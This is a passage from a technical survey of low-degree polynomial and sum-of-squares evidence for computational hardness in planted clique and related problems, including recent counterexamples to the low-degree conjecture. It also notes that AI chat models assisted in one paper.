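Recovery works similarly through power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by M. Each multiplication stretches the component along the leading eigenvector by at least a factor of 1 + ε relative to the others. After about (log n)/ε multiplications, this component dominates, and every entry of the resulting vector is again a polynomial whose degree is of order log n.

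A general polynomial of degree log n has about n^(log n) terms, and for most such polynomials no method is much faster than adding up the terms, though the trace of a matrix power can be computed quickly by repeated matrix multiplication. Low-degree polynomials can therefore be more powerful than polynomial-time algorithms, which makes a proof that they fail more convincing as evidence of hardness. A more serious concern is that some high-degree polynomials can be computed quickly. The determinant of an n × n matrix has degree n, yet Gaussian elimination computes it in polynomial time. Treating low-degree failure as evidence of hardness means assuming that such polynomials do not help with natural statistical problems.

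For slower algorithms, the rule of thumb is that degree D corresponds to a running time of about exp(D), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Planted clique fits this rule well, since the lower bound rules out degrees up to nearly log² n and the quasi-polynomial search runs in time exp(log² n) = n^(log n). Many other problems require degree n^δ for some δ > 0 in their hard regime, which corresponds to a running time of exp(n^δ), so planted clique is among the easiest of the hard problems in this sense. The rule is too coarse to distinguish an algorithm that takes n steps from one that takes n².

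Wein points out that the evidence for the rule is one-sided above degree log n, because he knows of no proof that polynomials of higher degree succeed where the slower algorithms do. Even for planted clique, nobody had written down a proof that degree log² n suffices in the hard regime, or that degree log n suffices for a clique of size ε√n.

### Which algorithms the method covers

Counts of small subgraphs are low-degree polynomials by definition. Low-degree polynomials also approximate local algorithms on sparse graphs, which decide about each vertex using only its surroundings, and in several settings they approximate a constant number of rounds of message passing. Some message-passing algorithms need about log n rounds, and no one has yet proved that low-degree polynomials approximate those.

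Low-degree polynomials can approximate a spectral method only if there is a clear gap ε between the planted eigenvalue and the rest, because the required degree grows like (log n)/ε. The planted eigenvalue must also be the largest in absolute value. If the matrix M has a huge negative eigenvalue, high powers of M amplify it and obscure the signal, although a standard eigenvalue routine would still find the largest positive eigenvalue.

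No general theorem proves that the failure of low-degree polynomials implies the failure of convex programs or of Markov chains such as the Metropolis process. *Low-degree polynomial methods in average-case complexity*, a workshop report from the American Institute of Mathematics, adds to these algorithms the greedy search that finds cliques of about log₂ n vertices in a null graph. It considers it possible, or even likely, that low-degree polynomials cannot imitate some algorithms of this kind. The method therefore seems better suited to planted problems than to optimizing over pure noise.

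The definition of success also has a technical weakness. A polynomial that does not separate P and Q by means and standard deviations might still work as a detector with a well-chosen cutoff. The workshop participants proved that this cannot happen in some special cases. Suppose Q fills a matrix with independent Gaussian noise, and P is a distribution over matrices with some noise added. If the advantage tends to zero at degree log n · log log n, then the signed count of any fixed connected pattern has almost the same distribution under P as under Q, so no cutoff on that count works. The question remains open for general low-degree polynomials.

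### Recovery without a null distribution

Recovery involves only P, so it needs a measure other than the advantage. Wein and Tselil Schramm introduced one in 2022. Let x be 1 if vertex 1 belongs to the clique and 0 otherwise. Their measure is the smallest mean squared error, E_P[(f(Y) − x)²], that any polynomial f of degree at most D achieves. Always answering k/n, whatever the graph, gives an error of about k/n, which is 0.0001 for a clique of 100 among a million vertices.

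For k = n^a with a < 1/2, no polynomial of degree up to nearly log² n improves on this trivial error by more than a vanishing fraction. For a > 1/2 and any chosen power of 1/n, some polynomial of constant degree has an error below that power. Once the error is far below 1/n, rounding the estimate for each vertex to 0 or 1 recovers the whole clique.

These bounds are harder to prove than bounds on the advantage. The products χ_S are correlated under P, because the clique links the edges to one another. An exact formula for the error exists, but it involves inverting a huge matrix of correlations between polynomials. One way to avoid the inversion is to expand in the independent random choices used to generate the graph, namely the choice of clique vertices and the outcome of each coin flip, instead of in the observed edges.

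Deducing recovery bounds from detection bounds would be simpler, and for some problems a reduction does this for algorithms in general. The American Institute of Mathematics report describes an attempt to do it directly for polynomials, using a classical argument in which the statistician only has to distinguish two candidate signals. The attempt gave weak bounds, because a statistician who knows a candidate signal can look for that one, which is much easier than finding an unknown signal.

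Recovery bounds are especially hard to deduce from detection when detection is the easier task. One example is an n × n symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise with a hidden block. Each index joins the block with probability n^(−1/4), so the block has about n^(3/4) indices, and λ is added to every entry whose row and column are both in the block. As with Bresler and Jiang's dense group of n^(3/4) vertices, detection needs λ to be about n^(−1/2), and the known recovery algorithms need about n^(−1/4). With unlimited computation, recovery would be possible down to about n^(−3/8). Between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/4), detection is easy, so the advantage is large and the usual argument yields nothing about recovery.

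*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026) shows that the size of the advantage is still informative. Suppose an efficient algorithm could recover the block. Adding and subtracting fresh noise turns the matrix into two copies with independent noise. We run the algorithm on the first copy and check how well its answer matches the second. If the matrix is planted, the match is good with at least constant probability. If it is null, the answer is independent of the second copy, so a good match is exponentially unlikely. Recovery would therefore give a detector with a very low false-alarm rate. For λ just below n^(−1/4), this rate would be roughly exp(−n), whereas the squared advantage is only about exp(√n).

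The next step, which Li calls algorithmic contiguity, shows that these two numbers are incompatible. Suppose the squared advantage is at most Δ, and we hide one planted instance among M null instances, with M much larger than Δ. The squared advantage for detecting that the collection contains a planted instance is the original divided by M, so it is close to zero. According to the low-degree heuristic, no efficient algorithm can tell this collection from M null instances. But a detector with a false-alarm rate far below 1/M could, because if we ran it on every instance, it would often flag the planted one and almost never flag any other.

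Li concludes that, for λ = n^(−a) below the known recovery threshold, even a rough estimate of the block takes time exp(n^(2a−o(1))), which matches the best known algorithms. The argument also derives known thresholds more simply for hidden submatrices, dense subgraphs and communities in networks. It gives new evidence for some harder models, such as recovering many unknown rotations from noisy comparisons between pairs of them.

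Schramm and Wein's theorem is unconditional but applies only to polynomials. To reach a conclusion about all algorithms, Li assumes that the low-degree heuristic holds for the collection of M instances. Because that collection lacks some of the symmetry that the heuristic's original form requires, Li presents the results as conditional evidence.

### Statistical queries

An older way to restrict algorithms is the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. It applies when the data are independent samples from an unknown distribution. The algorithm can choose any function of a single sample and receive the function's average, up to a bounded error that an adversary controls, without direct access to the samples. It may do unlimited computation between queries, and its complexity is the number of queries and the accuracy they need. A planted clique instance is one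 graph rather than a list of samples, so researchers study a bipartite version, in which each sample is a row of the adjacency matrix, or treat the graph as many weaker copies of itself.

Brennan, Bresler and colleagues proved in 2021 that statistical queries and low-degree tests are almost equivalent. Wein explains that the equivalence is between the two standard ways of proving lower bounds. One uses the statistical dimension, which bounds the number of queries, and the other uses the low-degree advantage. Under reasonable assumptions, a bound on either quantity gives a bound on the other. The result extends the low-degree method to algorithms that do arbitrary computation on averages, which polynomials do not obviously include.

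The two classes of algorithms still differ in power. On planted constraint satisfaction problems, statistical query algorithms need quadratically more constraints than the best known polynomial-time algorithms. They also do worse than spectral methods on multi-dimensional arrays, as in Maleki and colleagues' four-dimensional example. In both cases, this is because estimating the largest eigenvalue of a matrix through noisy averages takes more samples than computing it from the samples themselves. The statistical query model can also err in the other direction, because it doesn't limit computation between queries. A problem can therefore be easy in the model even though nobody believes it has a polynomial-time algorithm. Both statistical query algorithms and low-degree polynomials fail on noise-free parity equations.

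Wein considers statistical queries a less reliable guide to the hardness of planted problems than low-degree polynomials. He knows of no statistical query results that reproduce sharp thresholds or gaps between detection and recovery, whereas low-degree polynomials reproduce both.

### The record and Hopkins's conjecture

Wein's survey lists several dozen problems with a statistical-computational gap where low-degree predictions agree with the best known algorithms. They include sparse principal components, finding many kinds of hidden structure in graphs, and optimization problems with nothing planted. The stochastic block model divides a network into communities and connects members of the same community more often. For this model, the predictions match a sharp threshold that physicists had conjectured. According to Li, later work showed that this threshold is not the limit for efficient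 algorithms when there are many more than √n communities.

This record is impressive, but it compares low-degree polynomials with known algorithms, many of which amount to low-degree polynomials themselves. It is good evidence that the method summarizes current techniques, but weaker evidence that no new technique will do better.

Some predictions are also incomplete. A graph is k-colourable if its vertices can be coloured with k colours so that adjacent vertices always differ. A spectral method refutes k-colourability in G(n, 1/2) when k is well below √n, but the low-degree lower bound only covers k well above n^(2/3). With a million vertices, the range from about 1,000 to 10,000 colours is undecided. Extending the lower bound to smaller k would require planting a colouring that low-degree polynomials cannot detect. Participants in the American Institute of Mathematics workshop showed that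 one natural family of constructions fails because a signed count of four-vertex cycles detects the colouring.

To make the method's scope precise, Samuel Hopkins proposed a formal conjecture in his 2018 doctoral thesis. It covers detection problems that meet four conditions:

- The data consist of one observation for each group of m underlying variables out of n, where m is fixed. In planted clique the variables are the vertices and m = 2.
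- Under Q, the observations are independent and have the same distribution.
- P does not change when the n underlying variables are relabelled.
- The problem tolerates noise: the algorithm has to detect a version of P in which a small constant fraction of the observations has been replaced by fresh draws from Q.

For such problems, Hopkins conjectured that if the advantage stays bounded at some degree D ≥ (log n)^(1+ε), with ε > 0 fixed, then no polynomial-time algorithm achieves strong detection on the noisy version. (For data that are not binary, his definition limits the number of variables in each term instead of the degree.) Requiring slightly more than log n leaves a margin above the degree that spectral methods need. The noise condition excludes noise-free XOR, which Gaussian elimination solves.

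Planted clique meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because its clique has no missing edges. If we redraw 10 percent of the pairs, about 5 percent of the edges inside the clique disappear. If the conjecture is true, this noisier problem is hard when the clique size is below √n. The conjecture does not strictly apply to the original problem.

Proving the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, so nobody expects a proof soon. One polynomial-time algorithm is enough to refute it, if the algorithm succeeds on a problem where all four conditions hold and the advantage is bounded. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues presented such a counterexample in 2025.

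## Sum-of-squares lower bounds

The low-degree method began as a step in a proof about another class of algorithms, the sum-of-squares (SoS) hierarchy. An SoS algorithm searches for an algebraic proof that an instance has no solution, so it is a refuter. The search is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. According to *High-dimensional estimation via sum-of-squares proofs* (Raghavendra, Schramm and Steurer, 2018), the first few levels of the hierarchy capture the vast majority of algorithms from several decades of research on combinatorial optimization. A proof that SoS fails on a problem therefore rules out many approaches.

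### A clique as a system of equations

To ask whether a graph has a clique of size k, we give each vertex i an unknown x_i, which is 1 if the vertex is in the clique and 0 if not. The k-cliques are then exactly the solutions of these equations:

- x_i² = x_i for every vertex i, which forces x_i to be 0 or 1
- x_i·x_j = 0 for every pair i, j without an edge
- x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n = k

A sum of squares of real numbers is never negative, so if a system of polynomial equations implies that some sum of squares equals −1, the system has no real solution. A sum-of-squares (SoS) refutation proves this by writing −1 as a sum of squares of polynomials plus polynomial multiples of the equations. Its degree d is the highest degree of any term in that expression.

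For example, take four vertices joined in a ring by the edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. To prove that this graph contains no triangle, we expand (1 − x₁ − x₃)² and simplify. The equations let us replace x₁² by x₁, x₃² by x₃ and x₁x₃ by 0, which leaves 1 − x₁ − x₃. The unjoined pair 2, 4 works the same way, and adding the two results gives

(1 − x₁ − x₃)² + (1 − x₂ − x₄)² = 2 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄).

For a triangle, the right-hand side would be 2 − 3 = −1. This is a degree-2 refutation.

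The eigenvalue bound on cliques is also a degree-2 proof. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of the ±1 matrix A, then λ·Σx_i² − Σ A_ij·x_i·x_j is a sum of squares of linear polynomials. Under the equations, this sum of squares equals λk − (k² − k), so k is at most λ + 1.

Higher degrees allow proof by cases. In a ring of five vertices, the largest clique has two vertices, but the best bound provable at degree 2 is √5, about 2.236. A degree-4 proof reaches the exact bound by splitting on whether vertex 1 is in the clique. If it is, only its neighbours 2 and 5 can also be in the clique, and not both, because they are not joined. If it is not, the other four vertices form two unjoined pairs (2, 4 and 3, 5), and each pair contributes at most one vertex. The proof combines the cases by multiplying the first argument by x₁ and the second by 1 − x₁, then adding them.

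Every unsolvable system has a refutation of some degree. Pablo Parrilo and Jean Lasserre independently showed around 2000 that semidefinite programming finds a degree-d refutation, if one exists, in time n^O(d).

### Pseudo-expectations

How can anyone prove that no degree-d refutation exists? Suppose we had a probability distribution over k-cliques in the graph. Averaging both sides of a refutation over this distribution would give −1 on the left and a non-negative number on the right, which is a contradiction. This argument uses only a few properties of averages, and only for polynomials of degree at most d. A pseudo-expectation Ẽ is any rule that assigns a number to each such polynomial and has the same properties:

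- Ẽ is linear, and Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ[x_i²·p] = Ẽ[x_i·p] for every vertex i, and Ẽ[x_i·x_j·p] = 0 for every unjoined pair, where p is any polynomial of degree at most d − 2.
- Ẽ[x₁ + … + x_n] = k.
- Ẽ[p²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most d/2.

A pseudo-expectation can exist even when the graph has no k-clique. In the ring of five, we can set Ẽ[x_i] to 1/√5, about 0.447, for every vertex, and Ẽ[x_i·x_j] to about 0.276 for joined pairs and 0 for unjoined pairs. The average clique size is then √5, about 2.236, which no real distribution over cliques of this graph can achieve. The square of every linear polynomial still has a nonnegative pseudo-expectation, so degree 2 cannot prove a bound below √5.

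The same idea works at degree 2 for a null graph on n vertices. Set Ẽ[x_i] = k/n for every vertex, and Ẽ[x_i·x_j] = 2(k/n)² for joined pairs and 0 for the rest. For a linear polynomial p = c + Σ a_i·x_i, a short calculation gives

Ẽ[p²] = (c + (k/n)·Σa_i)² + (k/n)(1 − k/n)·Σa_i² + (k/n)²·aᵀAa.

Only the last term can be negative. The smallest eigenvalue of A is about −2√n, so the last term is at least about −2√n·(k/n)²·Σa_i². The middle term is large enough to offset this as long as k is below about √n/2. So in a random graph with a million vertices, degree-2 SoS cannot rule out a clique of nearly 500 vertices, although the largest clique has about 33.

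### Pseudo-calibration

Uriel Feige and Robert Krauthgamer extended this guess to larger sets of vertices, giving every clique of the same size the same value and every other set the value 0. *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016) explains that some square then gets a negative value once k is well above n^(1/(d/2+1)), which is n^(1/3) for degree 4. The guess treats all vertices alike, but in a planted graph a vertex with more neighbours than average is more likely to belong to the clique, and polynomials of higher degree can exploit this discrepancy. Researchers added a correction that repaired the guess at degree 4, but degree 6 required too many corrections to work out by hand.

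Barak and colleagues replaced the guesswork with a single requirement, which they call pseudo-calibration. For every polynomial f(G, x) of low degree in both the edges of the graph G and the unknowns x,

E_Q[ Ẽ_G[f(G, x)] ] = E_P[ f(G, x) ].

The left side averages the pseudo-expectation Ẽ_G of f over null graphs G, and the right side averages the value of f at the true clique x over planted graphs. So the pseudo-expectation describes a clique that the null graph doesn't contain, but its low-degree statistics match those of a planted clique on average.

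The motivation is Bayesian. A planted graph usually determines its clique, so someone with unlimited time would assign each vertex a probability of 0 or 1 of belonging to it. Someone with limited time can only start from the prior probability k/n and adjust it using simple evidence, such as the vertex's number of neighbours.

The requirement determines the pseudo-expectation almost completely. Let x_U be the product of the unknowns x_i over a set U of vertices. We look for Ẽ_G[x_U] as a polynomial in the edge variables Y_ij, which is a sum of the products χ_S from the low-degree method, each with some coefficient. To find the coefficient of χ_S, apply the requirement to f = χ_S·x_U. The left-hand side is then exactly the coefficient we want, because different products are uncorrelated under Q. The right-hand side is the mean of χ_S from the low-degree calculation with one change: the clique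 has to contain U as well as V(S), the vertices that S touches, because x_U is 0 otherwise. The coefficient is therefore about (k/n)^|U ∪ V(S)|, which gives

Ẽ_G[x_U] = Σ (k/n)^|U ∪ V(S)| · χ_S(G),

where the sum runs over all sets S of pairs for which U ∪ V(S) has at most τ vertices.

With τ = 2 and a single vertex, the formula becomes Ẽ_G[x₁] = (k/n)·(1 + (k/n)·Σ Y_1j). In a million-vertex graph with k = 100, a vertex with 500 more neighbours than average (one standard deviation) has about 1,000 more neighbours than non-neighbours, so its value is 10 percent above k/n. Applying Bayes's rule to the number of neighbours alone gives almost the same increase.

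Without the limit τ, the formula would give 0 on nearly every null graph, because these graphs contain no k-clique, and enormous values on the rare graphs that contain one. Raghavendra and colleagues describe the truncation at τ as projecting the planted distribution onto low-degree polynomials, which spreads it over typical graphs.

### Why positivity is hard to prove

Most of the required properties are easy to check. For example, Ẽ_G[x_U] = 0 whenever U contains a pair i, j not joined by an edge. Adding this pair to S or removing it does not change U ∪ V(S), so the terms of the sum pair up with a common factor 1 + Y_ij, which is 0.

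Ẽ_G[1] is the sum of (k/n)^|V(S)|·χ_S(G). This is the truncated likelihood ratio of the low-degree method, except that the truncation limits the number of vertices instead of the number of pairs. Its mean under Q is 1 and its standard deviation is the low-degree advantage. When the advantage is small, Ẽ_G[1] is close to 1 on nearly every null graph, and dividing all pseudo-expectations by Ẽ_G[1] makes the pseudo-expectation of 1 exactly 1.

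The remaining step is to prove that Ẽ_G[p²] is never negative. This is equivalent to proving that the moment matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. The rows and columns of this matrix correspond to sets of at most d/2 vertices, and its entry for the sets I and J is Ẽ_G[x_I·x_J]. Pseudo-calibration guarantees that Ẽ_G[p²] is non-negative on average over graphs for any fixed low-degree p. But the proof requires Ẽ_G[p²] to be non-negative for nearly every graph and for all p at once, including any p that depends on the graph.

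Standard results about the eigenvalues of coin-toss matrices were enough at degree 2, but no standard theorem describes the eigenvalues of the degree-4 moment matrix. For a graph with a million vertices, this matrix has about 500 billion rows, and its entries all depend on the same 500 billion coin tosses.

Barak and colleagues break the moment matrix into pieces according to the shape of the small graph S that connects I to J. The maximum size of a piece's eigenvalues depends on the smallest number of vertices whose deletion from the shape disconnects I from J. Cutting each shape at these vertices nearly factors the moment matrix into a product L·M·Lᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues if M has none. The parts of a shape can overlap in a vertex, which causes an error too large to ignore. They factor this error in the same way, then the error of that factorization, and so on until the remainder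 is negligible.

### The theorem

Barak and colleagues prove that there is a constant c such that, with high probability, degree-d SoS cannot rule out a clique of size

n^(1/2 − c(d/log n)^(1/2))

in a null graph. For any fixed d, the correction to the exponent 1/2 tends to zero, so no polynomial-time level of the hierarchy improves on √n by a power of n. To rule out cliques of size n^(1/2−ε), d has to be at least (ε/c)²·log n. The running time is then n^Ω(log n), which is quasi-polynomial, like exhaustive search. Because the theorem does not specify c, it gives no figure for a graph with a million vertices.

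Earlier lower bounds were much weaker at higher degrees. Meka, Potechin and Wigderson had shown that the degree-d sum-of-squares program fails for cliques of size up to about n^(1/d), and later work raised this to about n^(1/(d/2+1)) for even d. These bounds left open whether some constant-degree program could succeed for cliques of size n^0.01.

The theorem is about refutation, but it also rules out the natural SoS detector, which finds the largest k with a valid pseudo-expectation and compares that k with a cutoff. It rules out some recovery algorithms too. A planted graph has a pseudo-expectation of the right size built from its random part alone. This pseudo-expectation contains no information about the clique, so an algorithm that starts from it can't use it to recover the clique.

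Wein cautions that every SoS lower bound applies to one way of writing the problem as equations, and other ways may be more powerful. For example, the program here only requires Ẽ[x₁ + … + x_n] = k. A stricter program would also require Ẽ[(x₁ + … + x_n − k)·p] = 0 for other polynomials p.

### SoS and low-degree evidence compared

Many researchers regard an SoS lower bound as stronger evidence of hardness than a low-degree one, partly because SoS algorithms still work after adversarial changes to the data. Planting a clique of 10,000 vertices in a million-vertex graph adds about 25 million edges, so counting edges detects it easily. An adversary can defeat the count by deleting 25 million edges outside the clique, about 0.01 percent of the total. These deletions do not defeat SoS, because the clique still solves the equations and no valid proof can rule it out. In a null graph, deleting edges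 only adds equations of the form x_i·x_j = 0, which makes refutation easier. Wein notes that SoS methods can also simulate message-passing algorithms and make them robust to some corruption of the input, whereas low-degree polynomials seem useful mainly when the data follow a known random model.

Sum-of-squares (SoS) lower bounds concern refutation, so they need not imply that detection is hard. For planted clique, the known thresholds for refutation and detection are both √n, but Wein points to other problems where SoS does worse at detection than low-degree polynomials. Researchers have proposed a variant of SoS designed for detection, called the local statistics hierarchy.

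A proof by pseudo-calibration contains a low-degree lower bound for detection, because it has to show that Ẽ_G[1] is close to 1, which is a bound on the low-degree advantage. It also has to prove positivity, which is much harder. In this sense, SoS bounds of this kind are at least as strong as low-degree ones.

In *The power of sum-of-squares for detecting hidden structures*, Hopkins, Kothari and colleagues (2017) proposed the pseudo-calibration conjecture for a broad class of planted problems. It states that if degree-d SoS refutes typical null instances, then some polynomial of degree O(d·log n) also detects the planted solution. The gap between this polynomial's means under P and Q would exceed its standard deviation under Q by a factor polynomial in n. If the conjecture is true, bounding the low-degree advantage is enough to show that SoS fails, and this is often a short calculation.

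Hopkins and colleagues proved a weaker statement that uses a matrix instead of the single polynomial. Under their conditions, if degree-d SoS refutes null instances, there is a matrix whose entries are polynomials of degree O(d) in the data and whose largest positive eigenvalue averages at most 1 under Q and at least n^(10d) under P. The main condition is robustness to noise, meaning that a planted solution has to survive when fresh random values replace all but a small fraction of the data. Planted clique meets this condition if we allow the clique to shrink. Keeping only the edges within a random set of n^0.99 vertices turns a clique of size n^(a+0.01) into one of about n^a. The theorem covers many other planted problems, including random constraint satisfaction and community detection in networks. For all of them, an eigenvalue computation can replace a large semidefinite program.

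This does not prove the conjecture, because the matrix may also have a huge negative eigenvalue, and in that case low-degree polynomials can fail to imitate a spectral method. Wein's 2025 survey still describes the conjecture as open. Even if it is true, both methods can fail on the same problem, as they do on noise-free XOR.

### Lower bounds for other problems

The positivity proof for planted clique was so specific to that problem that each new problem seemed to need its own proof. *Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems* (Potechin and Rajendran, 2020) generalized the proof into a list of conditions that guarantee a positive semidefinite moment matrix. The paper used these conditions to prove lower bounds for sparse and tensor principal component analysis, and for a variant of planted clique in which the hidden group is only slightly denser than the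 rest of the graph.

In this variant, the group has at most n^(1/2−ε) vertices and its edge density exceeds 1/2 by a small negative power of n. Potechin and Rajendran show that SoS cannot certify the absence of such a group even at degree n^(Cε), for some constant C > 0, where it takes far more than quasi-polynomial time. In a null graph, the densest group of n^(1/2−ε) vertices exceeds density 1/2 by only about n^(−1/4+ε/2). For a technical reason, the general conditions do not quite cover planted clique itself. They also do not cover the strongest bounds for random constraint satisfaction problems. The pseudo-expectations for those bounds fit the pseudo-calibration recipe too, but the proofs of their positivity are very different.

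Rajendran's dissertation, *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2022), presents these results as strong evidence that low-degree polynomials predict the limits of efficient algorithms. They are not fully independent evidence, since a proof by pseudo-calibration starts from the same low-degree calculation as the prediction. But positivity could have failed where the advantage was small, and it held in each of these problems.

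## How far low-degree predictions can be trusted

Hopkins attached conditions to his conjecture because low-degree predictions can fail without them. Each early counterexample violates a condition and shows why that condition is needed. Two later counterexamples, from 2025 and 2026, satisfy all the conditions.

### Failures without noise or symmetry

Gaussian elimination is the oldest example of an algorithm that succeeds where low-degree polynomials fail. Given 20,000 noise-free 3-XOR equations in n = 10,000 variables, it easily detects a planted solution, while low-degree polynomials need about n^(3/2), or a million, equations. Wein points out that methods from statistical physics also give the wrong prediction here. But elimination stops working once a small constant fraction of the right-hand sides is wrong, and researchers believe that the noisy problem is hard with far fewer than n^(3/2)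 equations. If they are right, the low-degree threshold still describes what fast algorithms can do when they have to tolerate errors.

Lattice reduction also depends on exact data. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm looks for short vectors in a lattice. Suppose a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space contains a hidden vector whose entries are all +1 or −1, and the solver must find that vector given the subspace. For n = 10,000, low-degree algorithms need d to be well below 100, while LLL works for every d up to 9,999 but fails if the data contain even a very small amount of noise.

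Justin Holmgren and Wein showed in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (2020) that the symmetry condition is necessary too. They used error-correcting codes, which are sets of strings (codewords) so far apart that a decoder can recover a codeword after some of its bits change. In a suitable code, the bits in any small set of positions of a random codeword are distributed like fair coin tosses, so the low-degree advantage is zero. Yet a fast decoder can distinguish a slightly corrupted codeword from coin tosses, because a string of coin tosses is usually far from every codeword. The decoder relies on the order of the bits, which a random reordering would destroy.

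The same paper refuted Hopkins's version for real-valued data. The noise in his version leaves most entries unchanged, and a single unchanged real number can encode a lot of data in its digits. The natural fix is to add a little Gaussian noise to every entry.

### A polynomial hidden in a graph

Relabelling the vertices of a graph moves whole rows and columns of its adjacency matrix, so the entries of one column stay together. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) used this in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* to hide a code in a graph distribution that has all the symmetry Hopkins required.

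The generator works in a finite field, a number system with q elements, where q is a power of two close to n. It draws a random polynomial p of degree below m and about n/2 random field elements α, and computes β = p(α) for each. It then writes each pair (α, β) in binary as a column of 2 log₂ q bits. For a graph with a million vertices, the columns form a block of 40 rows and 500,000 columns, which the generator copies into the adjacency matrix. It decides by coin toss whether to connect each remaining pair of vertices, then randomly relabels the vertices to hide the block.

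A random polynomial of degree below m takes independent, uniform values at any m − 1 different points, just as one point on a random line does not determine the line's height elsewhere. Any m − 1 entries of the matrix therefore look like coin tosses, and the low-degree advantage is exactly zero up to degree m − 1. At noise rate ε, where each entry is replaced by a fresh coin toss with probability ε, the construction allows m = n^(1−6ε).

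To detect the block, the algorithm guesses which vertices form the block's rows and in what order. If the guess is correct, the algorithm can read the pairs (α, β) from the columns. Noise corrupts some of the pairs, but at a noise rate of 1 percent, a 40-bit column has no errors about two thirds of the time. The algorithm then runs the Guruswami-Sudan list decoder, which finds every polynomial of degree below m that passes through more than √(nm) of n given points. In a null graph, with high probability, no guess yields a polynomial that fits enough points.

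A million vertices give about 10^240 ordered guesses, and in general the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps. It therefore refutes the stronger form of the conjecture, in which a bounded advantage at degree D rules out running times up to roughly n^D, but not the polynomial-time form. Buhai and colleagues came close to refuting the polynomial-time form with three-dimensional arrays that have two sides of length √(log n). Trying every order of these short sides takes fewer steps than any fixed power of n, so the test runs in polynomial time. Their result falls short because Hopkins's symmetry condition requires all sides to have the same length.

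The other example concerns eigenvalues. The null distribution consists of randomly rotated matrices with no positive eigenvalue. The planted distribution makes one eigenvalue slightly positive, by an amount that shrinks like a power of 1/n. Computing the largest eigenvalue detects the difference, even after mixing in a small proportion of a fresh null matrix. Polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) fail to detect it because the gap between the eigenvalues is so small. The conjecture does not cover this example, since the entries of the null matrices are not independent, but the example contradicts the common remark that polynomials of degree log n capture spectral methods.

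### The polynomial-time form fails

In July 2026, Songtao Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, removed the search over rows. His construction uses Reed–Muller codes, whose codewords list the values of a polynomial in m bits, of degree at most r, at all 2^m inputs. All arithmetic is modulo 2, and r is a fixed number, at least 3. The generator works as follows:

1. Fix a string x_i of m bits for every vertex i, with m proportional to log n.
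2. Fix K polynomials f₁, …, f_K of degree at most r, with K of order (log n)^r, and give vertex i the vector v_i = (f₁(x_i), …, f_K(x_i)).
3. Fill a symmetric K × K table B with coin tosses, keeping zeros on the diagonal.
4. Join vertices i and j if v_iᵀBv_j = 1.
5. Relabel the vertices at random.

The first two steps happen once for each n, with choices that ensure no small group of the vectors v_i sums to zero. There are at most n^L groups of L vectors, and if the vectors were random K-bit vectors, each group would sum to zero with probability 2^(−K). So when n^L is far below 2^K, very likely no group would sum to zero. This allows L of order K/log n, that is, (log n)^(r−1). The same count works for the v_i, which are not fully random, because every nonzero sum of the polynomials f₁, …, f_K takes the values 0 and 1 almost equally often.

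Any D edges, where D is at most L/2, touch at most L vertices, whose vectors are linearly independent. After a change of basis, the D edges become D different entries of the coin-toss table, so they are independent fair coins. The low-degree advantage is therefore exactly zero up to a degree of order (log n)^(r−1). For r = 3 this is (log n)², which is more than the conjecture requires.

Without noise, the adjacency matrix has rank at most K, which Gaussian elimination can detect. Noise destroys the low rank because every full column of the matrix contains wrong entries. Songtao Mao's test uses short columns instead. It takes a constant multiple of log n vertices as anchors, along with √n other vertices, and records for each of these other vertices a column of bits showing which anchors that vertex is joined to.

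These columns are so short that they would be linearly dependent even in a null graph. The test therefore lifts each column to a longer one by listing all products of at most s of its bits, where s is a small multiple of log n. With s = 2, the column (1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which contains the constant 1, the three original bits and their three pairwise products. In the actual test, the lifted columns have length n^α, for some α between 1/2 and 1. The test computes their rank by elimination and outputs "planted" if they are linearly dependent.

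In a null graph, the √n lifted columns lie in a space of far more than √n dimensions. A 2022 theorem by Bhandari and colleagues about Reed–Muller codes implies that these columns are linearly independent with high probability.

In a planted graph without noise, each bit of a vertex's column is a polynomial of degree at most r in the m bits of the vertex's hidden string, so a product of s such bits has degree at most rs. With suitable constants, the polynomials of degree at most rs form a space of fewer than n^(1/4) dimensions, so the lifted columns also span fewer than n^(1/4) dimensions.

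Noise corrupts some columns, but short columns often stay intact. With 60 anchors and a noise rate of 1 percent, about 55 percent of the columns are intact. In general, if the noise rate is a small enough constant, more than n^(1/4) columns stay intact. Because these columns are vectors in fewer than n^(1/4) dimensions, they must be linearly dependent, and adding the corrupted columns doesn't change that. The test works without information about which columns are intact or how the generator relabelled the vertices.

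The elimination takes fewer than n² steps, and the whole test runs in time O(n²), which is linear in the size of the graph. A version with n^(1/4) columns runs in time below n because it reads only a tiny part of the adjacency matrix.

The theorem covers only small noise rates, but this is enough to refute the conjecture, which claimed hardness at every fixed positive rate. A more interesting limit is that nobody knows how to generate these graphs from scratch in polynomial time. Random choices of the polynomials and strings almost always work, but an advantage of exactly zero requires choices that are guaranteed to work. The sampler therefore receives them as advice, a string supplied from outside for each n, though the detection algorithm needs none. A more explicit version reduces the advice to a seed of order (log n)^r bits, but finding a good seed by brute force takes more than polynomial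 time.

The paper also describes how ChatGPT models contributed. Songtao Mao first asked GPT 5.4 whether several code-based constructions could be made symmetric under relabelling while keeping an efficient decoder, and got the answer that the approach could not do both. He then turned from decoding to eigenvalues and similar statistics, and later gave GPT 5.6 his ideas for removing short dependencies. Several rounds of discussion led to the final construction and the rank argument. GPT 6 helped reduce the running time from polynomial to linear. Mao reports that he checked every proof independently.

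### Failures in more natural problems

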